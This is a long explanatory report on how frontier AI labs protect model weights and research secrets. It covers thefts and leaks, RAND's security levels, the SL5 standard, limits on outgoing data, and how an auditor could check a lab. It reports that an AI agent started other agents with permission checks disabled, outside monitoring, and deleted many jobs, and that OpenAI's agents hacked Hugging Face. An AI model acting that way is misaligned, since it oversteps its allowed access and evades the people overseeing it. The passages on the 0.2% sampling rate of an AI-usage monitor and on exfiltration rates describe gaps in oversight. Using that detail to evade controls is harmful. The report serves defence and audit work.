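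Ding took know-how about infrastructure, and the public accounts do not mention model weights. He didn't need to hack anything, because Google had given him access for his job. Google lacked an effective check on employees copying confidential material to private accounts, and Ding did this for almost a year.

A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. In August, a federal judge acquitted Ding of espionage but upheld the trade-secret conviction, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing the remaining conviction, according to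 MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). They are Ding's company, an investment firm called MiraclePlus, and three partnerships connected with that firm. The acquittal did not prevent this because the sanctions law covers those who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of trade secrets, whether or not a state was behind it.

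**Mythos Preview, April 2026.** Fortune reported that outsiders got into this model through a contractor's access. They used it without permission but are not known to have copied its weights. The weak point was control over a contractor's access, much as in the Target breach.

### Has a state stolen a frontier model?

As of early December 2026, no lab, court or government has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. A September 2026 advisory from the NSA, FBI and CISA comes closest to an official accusation, but it concerns distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). None of the known cases clearly needed more than OC3-level resources.

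The simplest explanation for the lack of known thefts by states is that no state has stolen a model's weights, but one might have done so undetected, because such a theft is easy to miss. Copying the file leaves the original in place, and the model keeps running as before. The evidence is in records of who read the file and how much data left the network. A lab may not keep those records long enough, and a skilled intruder may be able to alter them.

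Experience elsewhere suggests that such intrusions often stay hidden. RAND says most long-running operations by states and similarly capable groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security, so it would be surprising if AI labs were immune.

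A lab that discovers a theft may not announce it. The public learned of the OpenAI intrusion from a newspaper more than a year later. A lab might stay quiet for fear of losing customers or helping other attackers, while a government might want to watch the thief without revealing what it knows. The thief has even less reason to disclose the theft, and if a state used the stolen model only inside its own agencies, outsiders would have little to notice.

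How much the lack of news about a theft should reassure us depends on how often such thefts become public. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen a particular model, and a one-in-five chance that such a theft would have become public by now. Hearing nothing should lower your estimate only to about 44%. If four out of five such thefts became public, it should fall to about 17%. Nobody knows the true rate, but what RAND's experts said about state attacks suggests it is closer to the lower one. The lack of news is therefore little reassurance, though it doesn't suggest that a theft has happened.

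A lack of reports is much better evidence about open leaks than about secret thefts. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks both became public quickly. If someone had posted the weights of a leading closed model since then, people would very probably have downloaded it, tested it and worked out where it came from.

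## What security standards would a lab have to meet?

The right standard for a lab depends on which attackers it has to keep out, and each of RAND's five security levels (SLs) corresponds to one class of attacker. RAND defines a level by its result, for example that a system "can likely thwart" criminal gangs, and lists the measures a lab would need, at a minimum, to achieve it. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 has also taken every measure listed for SL1 and SL2.

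A lab could implement every measure on a list and still not achieve the intended security, because a gang might find a weakness that the experts overlooked. RAND therefore offers the lists as benchmarks to guide security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Even so, later standards for AI labs build on them.

### From SL1 to SL5

| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
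| Should stop | Amateurs | A lone professional | Criminal gangs and insiders | Most state operations | Most top-priority state operations |
| Security team | Can be one person | On call day and night | 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is more | About 100 or more | No new figure |
| Independent layers of defence | No figure | No figure | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Deadline for security updates on staff devices | 2 weeks | 7 days | 2 days if critical | As SL3 | As SL3 |

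An independent layer is one that should hold even if the attacker has defeated all the others. More layers are needed against state attackers because they are likely to have several unknown software flaws available at once.

At SL1, the lab encrypts its weights, gives access only to the groups of employees who need it, and logs who opens the files. Staff log in with a password and a second proof of identity. This costs little, since a lab gets much of it by using a modern cloud provider. RAND advises labs at this level not to build their own security tools, because these would probably add more flaws than they fixed.

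SL2 mostly means applying good industry practice across the whole lab. Weights may be stored only on servers. Researchers at AI labs sometimes still kept them on laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Staff log in with physical security keys, the lab reviews its suppliers, and outside testers try to break in before anyone calls the system secure. These measures cause modest inconvenience, but they don't address insider threats, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a lab at this level.

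Researchers would start to notice the restrictions at SL3. Nobody may read the weights directly, not even people with permission to work on them, and many existing tools for debugging models or studying their inner workings break this rule. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code. The lab screens people with access every six months, and hires elite security testers, who are given the system's design, its code and an employee's login.

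An SL4 lab no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware to protect the most critical points. It keeps the weights in physically separate storage, uses hardware to limit outgoing connections, and bans phones nearby. The lab delays any change to the code that handles the weights by at least 24 hours, so that more people can spot a malicious one. RAND suspects standard cloud services can't meet these requirements. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail the security review because it relies on so much other code. The lab would have to put great effort into securing that software or write its own. The security team can also veto product decisions.

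RAND cautiously defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. At this level, armed guards protect the model weights, which nobody works with alone. Senior staff get bodyguards because a state might threaten them. If a production system fails and the only quick repair would break a security rule, the system stays down. In 2024 RAND thought that no lab could reach SL5 yet, and that labs would probably need help from the national security agencies to do so.

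RAND doesn't estimate what each level would cost. Assuming a security specialist costs $500,000 a year, a team of 100 would cost $50 million a year, which is modest compared with the hundreds of millions it takes to develop a leading model. At SL4 and SL5, new data centres and slower research would probably be a bigger burden than salaries. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the expensive measures at the top levels, especially those that would hurt productivity and collaboration.

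### What RAND wanted labs to do first

RAND picked out eight urgent priorities, none of which the leading labs had fully carried out in 2024:

- Write a security plan that covers the full range of threats to the weights.
- Move all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems.
- Cut the number of people with access.
- Harden the interfaces through which people use the model, so that they can't copy it.
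- Set up a programme against insider threats.
- Build several layers of defence.
- Hire advanced outside testers who imitate realistic attackers.
- Use confidential computing, which protects the weights while a chip is working with them.

RAND thought labs could do most of this within about a year if they made it a priority, though confidential computing would be harder. It estimated that defences against the most capable states might take about five years to develop and deploy. RAND wanted that work to start soon, and doubted it would happen unless someone pushed for it.

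### Fewer copies and fewer people

A lab can't protect copies of its model weights that it doesn't know about. At SL2, researchers may still copy the weights to other servers and the lab doesn't have to track every copy, but it must either block copies that break its security rules or regularly search its network for them. From SL3, the lab must keep the weights in a few central places, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy.

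RAND also suggests limiting how many people can access the weights at SL3. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights through a connection that lets little data out, up to 50 may work with them in an isolated room, and up to 20 may make copies. Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argues that the number matters less if most people can use a model without being able to copy it.

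### Using a model without being able to copy it

RAND describes three ways to do this at SL3. One is to offer only functions that the security team has checked. A customer sends text and gets text back, and a researcher fine-tuning the model sends training signals and gets results, but neither sees the weights. The team has to check carefully, because if a function returns any single weight on request, someone could call it a trillion times and copy the model.

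Another option is to let researchers run any code on a server that releases very little data. RAND gives the example of a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying out a two-terabyte model would take about 570 years. Finally, researchers can work freely with the weights in a room with no outside connections, if nobody can carry electronic devices in or out. This gives them the most freedom, but it is expensive and hard to provide for many people.

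Encryption protects model weights in storage and on the network, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to use them, and an intruder who controls the computer may then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the weights inside a protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the machine can't read. RAND says that to protect weights, this area must create and keep the encryption key itself, run only code that the lab has audited and signed, and output only the model's response.

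RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes gaps that remain. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for part of the protection, and chip makers' threat models leave out physical attacks. An intruder might also combine individually approved operations into a sequence that leaks data.

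For SL5, RAND would like a sealed device that stores the weights and physically cannot output them. Such devices already exist for encryption keys, but RAND knew of none for AI models in 2024. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still treated the idea as a research goal for settings where a trusted execution environment isn't enough.

### How a limit on outgoing data works

If an attacker gets past all of this, the lab can still slow the theft by limiting how much data can leave each day. For example, a connection of one gigabit per second could send a two-terabyte model in about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft would take 200 days. That would give the security team more than six months to notice, and the model would be older by the time the thief had all of it.

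The 200-day estimate is too long, though, because a thief doesn't need the whole file. Models often still work well when each weight takes up 4 bits instead of the 16 assumed here, which cuts the time to 50 days. Many models also consist of separate "experts", only some of which are used for any given word, and RAND warns that a quarter of such a model might be enough to be dangerous. Stealing that quarter at 4 bits per weight would take twelve and a half days. RAND advises labs to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the file.

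RAND's own limits are much tighter than 10 gigabytes a day. Its example for SL4 is 5% of the model's size per year across all connections, which for this model is 100 gigabytes. The full file would take 20 years, and a tenth of it two years. At SL5 no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave an isolated network in any form, including discs that people carry out. (For a model this small, that is looser than 5% a year, but the SL4 limit on network links still applies.)

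The experts disagreed strongly about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly harm it. A tight limit is far more practical for a model that only the lab's own staff use than for a public product. A limit of a hundred gigabytes a year would allow roughly 17 billion words of plain English, or about 80 words per user for a product with 200 million users. The lab could run copies of the model in many data centres, each with its own limit, but a thief who got into several could take a different piece of the model from each.

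Even a well-chosen limit leaves other ways out:

- It does nothing about a thief who walks out with a drive, or finds a backup outside the protected area.
- It doesn't prevent distillation, which works from the model's ordinary answers.
- Research secrets are small enough to fit in an email.
- An intruder can misuse the model where it is, without taking it anywhere.
- Someone who controls the limit can raise it. This is why RAND wants the SL4 limit in hardware, for example in cables that can't carry more.

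### Staff, buildings and suppliers

Technical limits are weakest against the people who run them. For staff with direct access to the weights, RAND recommends a programme at SL4 modelled on the US one for people who handle nuclear weapons, with some monitoring and, if possible, support from counterintelligence agencies. Colleagues can also help by reporting concerns. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. A cheap, well-run way to report concerns might therefore do as much good as an expensive background check.

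A company can't investigate its staff the way a government can. Thiergart and colleagues propose a private version of the long questionnaire that Americans fill in for a security clearance, followed by interviews for the most sensitive jobs. They admit that this may not be enough against a leading state, and that privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely a lab can monitor its employees. Vetting is also the part of security most likely to do harm when done badly, since a lab can drive away good researchers or end up treating foreign ones as suspects.

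For physical security, SL3 requires at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public area and the servers, and a search for hidden devices about once a month. At the highest levels, the lab must also shield rooms to contain radio and electrical signals that could reveal what the computers are doing.

Suppliers need comparable protection if they can reach anything sensitive. For SL4, RAND wants labs to check the source code in all their hardware, and it calls network cards and AI chips a particularly large gap. This gap is hard for labs to close themselves. They can inspect a sample of chips on arrival, but an attacker who altered the design in the factory could bypass every other defence, and few companies make chips that a frontier lab could use instead.

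### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, set out to turn RAND's top level, SL5, into detailed requirements. It worked with security staff from frontier labs, data-centre companies and government, and published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. It wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to. That timeline roughly matches RAND's guess of five years from 2024.

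The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that the US standards agency publishes for government systems. An overlay keeps the original controls and adds stricter instructions, so a lab that already uses the catalogue can see what is new. It covers 43 controls in 10 of the catalogue's families, such as access control and personnel security. It leaves out many controls that SL5 would also need, because Thiergart and colleagues began with what takes longest to arrange, namely secure buildings, special hardware and a vetted workforce. Chip makers, for example, need years to add a security feature.

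In this design, the lab's most sensitive work happens on a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", the only places where computers can access the weights. Each enclave is in a single building, has a hardware limit on outgoing data, and runs only code that the lab has tested and signed. The surrounding rooms have no wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that admits one person at a time, and at least two cleared people must be present.

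Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. They expect such a lab to get more of its model's value from internal research than from customers, which makes isolation easier to accept. Isolation would still be very inconvenient, because researchers couldn't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, and a lab that trains one model across several sites might have to carry data between them on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that multi-site training would be possible at all.

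The draft acknowledges other gaps. It doesn't specify how many gigabytes may leave an enclave, and nobody yet has a reliable way to screen incoming data for material designed to corrupt a model. An important weakness for audits is that the draft lets a lab's own chief security officer or site security manager certify its buildings. The draft itself questions whether this gives any meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Self-certification clearly shouldn't be enough for the industry's most important buildings.

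IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that labs shouldn't have to reach SL5 alone. It proposes a two- to three-year effort to make SL5 possible, led by the White House and involving the defence, energy and intelligence agencies.

### Standards for research secrets

A lab that secures its model weights may still have its research secrets stolen. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published five matching security levels for these secrets, ISL1 to ISL5, based on the 44 attack methods they had identified. Six of those were new to the framework, including looking over someone's shoulder and drawing secrets out in conversation.

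The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people know the whole of an important method. ISL1 and ISL2 require little beyond good practice. ISL3 adds formal rules for classifying information, separate network sections, and a programme against insider threats. At ISL4 and ISL5, a lab might need shielded rooms, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

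Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting secrets to reduce productivity more than protecting weights does, because it restricts more of people's daily work. A lab that thinks attackers are more likely to go after its weights could choose a different level for each, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for secrets. That seems a sensible place for most labs to start, given how much the highest levels would restrict a research team.

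### Why the usual certificates aren't enough

Labs can already point to well-known security certificates and reports:

| Framework | What it is | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | An accounting firm's report on a company's controls | The controls suit general criteria and, in a "Type 2" report, worked over a period of months |
| ISO 27001 | An international standard for managing information security | The company has a system for finding and treating its security risks |
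| ISO 42001 | An international standard for managing AI | The company has a system for developing and using AI responsibly |
| NIST SP 800-53 | A catalogue of controls, with baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems | The company has the controls that the assessor checked, with the settings it chose |

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends NIST's high-impact baseline, or one of two other NIST frameworks, as a general guideline for protecting unreleased weights. It also points to published tables that match NIST's controls to those in ISO 27001, so a lab doesn't have to start over for each framework.

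ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 are written for companies of every kind and leave a lot for the company to decide. Under ISO 27001, the company chooses which parts of the business the certificate covers and which risks to accept. ISO 42001 covers much besides security. Neither standard specifies how capable an attacker the company must be able to stop. RAND's benchmarks include whole government standards as single items. NIST SP 800-171, which protects sensitive government information held by contractors, is one entry in the long list for SL3. The controls of FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US programme for approving cloud services, are one entry for SL4.

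A lab can pass a control in NIST SP 800-53 and still fail SL3. Control SC-7(10) requires an organisation to prevent the "exfiltration" of information, meaning its unauthorised removal, and to run tests as often as the organisation decides. Suppose a lab installs working software to scan outgoing traffic and tests it once a year, and an assessor passes the control. If 300 researchers can open the weights file directly, the lab fails SL3, which allows nobody to do that. Any one of those researchers might also find a way round the scanner.

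Thiergart and colleagues keep the wording of SC-7(10) but add a hardware limit that would make stealing the weights impractically slow even if nobody noticed the attempt. A lab with that limit and a lab with only the scanner could both truthfully claim to meet SC-7(10). Anyone reading a certificate therefore needs to check which systems it covers and how the lab specified the details the control leaves open.

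### Rules that an auditor can check

A security standard can be prescriptive, requiring specific measures such as installing critical updates within two days, or outcome-based, requiring a result such as keeping out a criminal gang and leaving the method to the lab. Prescriptive standards are much easier to audit. The auditor compares the update records with the deadline, and two competent auditors should agree. An outcome-based standard might require a lab to be able to stop an intelligence agency. No test can settle whether it would, so the auditor has to make a judgement that the lab can dispute.

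Labs can follow detailed rules without becoming secure. RAND warns that such rules may distract an organisation from its particular needs. They also go out of date, which is a serious problem when AI is changing how people attack computers. However, RAND observes that general frameworks increasingly let each organisation define its own requirements, which can lead to "wildly different" ideas of what is enough. Those differences matter more when a theft could harm people outside the company.

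*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, puts security requirements somewhere in the middle of this range. Experts know a lot about security in general but are still unsure which attacks on AI systems will work and which defences will stop them. The paper suggests that regulators draw on the knowledge of national security agencies, which have more experience with state attackers than most companies.

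A workable compromise is to specify the required result, list measures that normally achieve it, and let a lab substitute another measure if it can show that the substitute works as well. RAND's rule on interfaces at SL3 is close to this. Nobody may have the kind of access that makes copying easy, and the lab can choose among several ways to prevent that access. An auditor can measure some results directly, such as how much data a cable carries, regardless of the lab's policies. A standard should use such physical limits wherever possible and keep broad judgements for what nobody can measure, such as whether the security team really has the power to say no.

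### Can any standard stop a top state?

Some security experts think SL5 is out of reach for a file that a lab uses every day. A few of those RAND consulted claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder the top operations of the most capable states. Good evidence supports these doubts. Intelligence agencies have lost some of their most sensitive tools, and attackers got malicious software onto computers in Iran's nuclear facilities that were not connected to the internet. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers.

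The Iranian case is less discouraging for AI labs because those attackers wanted to do damage and only had to get a small program in, whereas stealing a model requires getting hundreds of gigabytes out. A physical limit on outgoing data still works when other defences have failed. It wouldn't stop an agent from walking out with a drive, but it forces a state to risk sending someone into a guarded building.

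Using a model every day also doesn't have to give people access to its file. RAND gives the example of the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. People rely on these organisations' secret keys constantly, but the keys stay inside sealed devices that use them without revealing them. The comparison is limited because a key is tiny and does one simple job, while a large model has to run on many chips that exchange data at great speed, and researchers keep wanting to change it.

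A security standard can be worth having even if the best intelligence services could still defeat it. If a top state needed one of its few largest operations to break into a lab, that lab would be safe from most other attackers, and from that state too whenever it had more urgent targets.

For a model that serves the public over the internet, though, the sceptics are probably right for now. A government that could not tolerate a rival state having a particular model would have to require the lab to keep it on an isolated network. The isolation has to begin before training does, because a thief can copy a half-trained model and finish training it.

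## How secure are the leading labs today, and how does anyone know?

The latest public estimate puts OpenAI and Anthropic near the middle of RAND's scale. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both companies at or just below SL3, the level that should stop criminal gangs and insiders but not states. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

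Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the labs' spending on security does not match the risks they describe.

In Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Rosen says better security would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can access. These steps could slow the labs' work. Rosen wants the government to help by sharing classified threat assessments and expertise, while Neuberger thinks it should require the labs to do more.

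Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable but applies mostly to the favourable half of the rating. Without access, RAND couldn't read the logs, count the people able to copy the weights or test the limits on outgoing data. It could still learn that a lab falls short, because one missing measure is enough and the lab may have publicly admitted to it. Confirming that a lab meets SL3 would require checking every measure on the list.

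Earlier outsiders reached similar conclusions. In 2024 Ladish put AI companies at SL2 to SL3. That June The Washington Times (2024) described security at some top labs as "pitiful", based on the work of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies and had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs. In 2026 the newsletter attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, judged frontier companies to be broadly at SL3. These estimates suggest the labs have gained at most one level in two years, and even that improvement may not be real, because the estimates come from different people with different evidence.

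### What Anthropic admits

Anthropic's own documents support the December ratings. The company grades its safeguards on a scale of AI Safety Levels, and its strongest models get "ASL-3" protections. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, explains that ASL-3 should protect the weights against most attackers, with three exceptions:

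- State-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example through new methods of attack or by compromising an insider.
- About ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build new attacks from zero-days.
- Sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic defines as those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access.

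The exception for insiders matters most for the rating. An SL3 lab should be able to stop a disgruntled employee, but Anthropic's exception covers the employees best placed to steal a model. Any reader of the report can therefore see that Anthropic doesn't claim to meet SL3 in full, which supports Rosen's statement and makes RAND's lack of access less important. The definition also doesn't make clear whether "insiders" includes staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services host Claude.

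Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, and excluded states and sophisticated insiders from its scope. According to Faisal, the company admitted that it does not yet protect Claude Opus 4 and its stronger models well enough, and added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. The admission is credible because it is embarrassing, but the claim about other developers deserves less weight, since Anthropic has presumably not inspected their systems and has an interest in not looking worse than they do.

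The August report also revealed an internal model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad, and objected that Anthropic was still taking only ASL-3 precautions.

Both reports list the same ten security controls, including a limit on outgoing data, a second employee's approval for access to weights, hardware keys for logging in, and a rule that only approved software can run on staff devices. RAND recommends several of these, but the list doesn't show which of RAND's security levels Anthropic has reached. For example, Anthropic gives no figure for its limit on outgoing data, so outsiders can't tell whether it would delay a thief by days or by years.

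*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. There are good reasons to hide weaknesses from attackers, but the redactions mean that an outsider can't fully rely on any one of the ten, since each is more likely than not to have a hidden caveat.

Anthropic expects its model weights to become harder to protect. It keeps adding computers from providers whose security varies, and its models are improving faster than its defences. It also expects thieves to want the weights more as it closes off other ways of getting a model's abilities, such as distillation.

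### What went wrong at Anthropic

The incidents in the August report are better evidence of how the company's security works in practice. In April, contractors at data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key that let them use several models, including Mythos Preview. This is probably the intrusion that Fortune reported. The security blogger says Mythos Preview was accessible for about two weeks, and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody reached the weights. Anthropic acted quickly once it knew, but it was slow to detect the intrusion, and a thief with access to the weights could copy a lot of them in two weeks.

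In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic's automated monitoring didn't cover any of them. Staff found out only when one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the agent had copied something instead, staff might not have noticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of such computers.

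Even where monitoring exists, it can be sparse. For some internal traffic in which a model uses tools, Anthropic's monitor examines only 0.2% of requests. If it picks them at random, someone would have to make about 350 suspicious requests before the monitor was more likely than not to have examined one. This system is mainly meant to detect misbehaviour by AI models, and Anthropic has separate security monitoring for human intruders. But an employee could use an AI agent to help steal a model, so the low sampling rate matters for theft too.

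The longest failure was in Anthropic's filters for biological weapons content. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they were off for eleven months. The setting that disabled them also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught. A later review of the saved chats found no evidence of worrying misuse. Still, no one at Anthropic noticed for most of a year that this important safeguard was off, and a safeguard on the model weights could fail in the same way.

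Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing all this. Mowshowitz felt slightly more positive about the company afterward, on the assumption that it had not left out the worst. A lab that publishes its failures will look less secure than an equally careless lab that doesn't, so the number of known incidents is a poor way to rank companies' security.

### How Anthropic's commitments changed

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as the first model with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents the protections as preparation for models that might soon need them. At the time, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, defined ASL-3 by general goals and lists of required controls. Version 3 of the policy, in force by February 2026, dropped the lists because Anthropic had found them "overly rigid".

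This change makes the policy harder to audit. An auditor could check a list of controls item by item, but under the new version Anthropic can remove a control and still comply if it judges that the goal is met. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are today, but says it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. That is a fair caveat for any company to make about security, but it leaves outsiders with little to hold Anthropic to.

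Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends a higher level of security for the industry as a whole than Anthropic has itself. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy calls for protection against insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4).

The main security goal in Anthropic's roadmap is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic can choose which items to miss, and a capable attacker may need only a few unfixed weaknesses. The company also wants to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

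A more ambitious project is to test whether researchers could work on networks with no outside connection, as SL5 would require. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to put more people on the general improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. In October it reported that it had built a prototype and planned to run models in isolated environments soon, though it had not focused on corresponding physical security. Anthropic keeps a public, dated log of these changes, so outsiders can see when it delays a goal.

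Anthropic thinks its AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then, but the deadline for the main security goal is July. The SL5 Task Force hopes that labs will be able to move to SL5 on six months' notice by 2028 or 2029. If these forecasts are all right, Anthropic will have models that a state would badly want to steal a year or more before it can reach SL5, the security level meant to prevent such a theft.

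### OpenAI and the other labs

In September 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). Companies run such programmes to learn about flaws before criminals do, so the break-in is partly a sign of good practice. It is also evidence that a small team with a good AI model could get into OpenAI's systems, but it doesn't show that the team could have reached the model weights.

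The labs are also hiring people who know how spies work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Such people could help most in stopping spies from recruiting insiders, but hiring them shows only that the labs take the threat seriously.

The December ratings covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are a poor guide to security at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese labs. Linwei Ding's thefts from Google and the leak of Meta's LLaMA happened in 2023 or earlier, so both companies have had time to fix what went wrong. Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its flagship models, but someone could still steal or leak one before release.

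### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | Labs and dates | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating without inside access | OpenAI and Anthropic, December 2026 | That a lab lacks something a level requires | Whether the lab meets the level |
| Lab's own report | Anthropic, February and August 2026 | Which attackers the lab aims to stop, and which failures it admits | Whether the controls work, and what the lab left out |
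| Attack by outside researchers | OpenAI, September 2026 | That at least one way in existed | Whether the weights were within reach |
| Test with inside access | Anthropic, February to March 2026, on monitoring of AI models | How one control performs against a skilled tester | How secure the rest of the company is |

Security certificates couldn't settle whether OpenAI or Anthropic has reached SL3. Leading labs may well hold them, since business customers often ask for them. Anthropic writes that it has tried to "broadly align" its security programme with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, but that describes how the company designed the programme and is not by itself evidence that anyone certified it.

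The test with inside access is the closest of these to an audit. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI. The tester found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic already knew of weaknesses more severe than any of these, which Mowshowitz found worrying. Someone without inside access could not have found the new weaknesses by reading Anthropic's reports.

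METR's test was much narrower than an audit of how well Anthropic protects its weights. The company has since committed to embedding independent evaluators, with more access to models and internal information than outsiders usually get. This will improve public knowledge of its security only if the evaluators may examine the defences around the weights and publish a conclusion. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can already request an external review of the risk reports. Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not requested one for the August report, and wants it to do so next time.

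## How could an outside auditor check a lab's security?

Faisal reported that Anthropic objected to the December ratings because the raters had no access to its internal systems. An auditor with that access could learn far more, but a careless or dishonest lab could still mislead the auditor at every step. We can see how with an imaginary lab that says it protects its newest model to SL3, the level that should stop a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee.

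### Agreeing on the claim

A lab's claim that it meets SL3 is too vague to audit. The auditor and the lab first have to write down which models, sites and suppliers the claim covers, and which attacker the lab says it can stop. They also have to turn RAND's list of SL3 measures into tests with a clear pass mark. Brundage and colleagues suggest registering the questions and criteria in advance, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results.

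The auditor gets a written claim from the lab, ideally signed by a named executive. A lab that wants an easy audit will push for a narrow claim. It might cover the servers that handle customer requests but not the research computers, or the lab's own buildings but not its cloud providers. Every finding could then be true while the overall impression is false, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". One of their examples is a company that defends its public product well but leaves its training systems and weight storage much more exposed.

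Even a serious investigation can have a narrow scope. In August 2026 METR published an independent review of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the reviewers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, but the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. Readers could at least see this exclusion. Auditors should insist on publishing what their scope excludes, and on the right to widen it if they find something worrying.

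### Finding every copy

The lab then hands over a list of every place where it keeps the weights. At SL3 there should be only a few, with a record of who approved each full copy. The auditor shouldn't start from this list, because the list itself needs checking. The auditor can build a second list from records that the lab keeps for other reasons, such as cloud bills, backup schedules, and contracts with customers who run the model in their own data centres. It can also search the lab's storage for very large files and ask for the record of approval for each copy it finds.

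A careless lab will probably have forgotten a few copies of its model. A researcher may have saved a half-trained version, or a compressed one that a search for the original file would miss. A thief hopes to find these copies, and a patient auditor has a good chance of finding them first.

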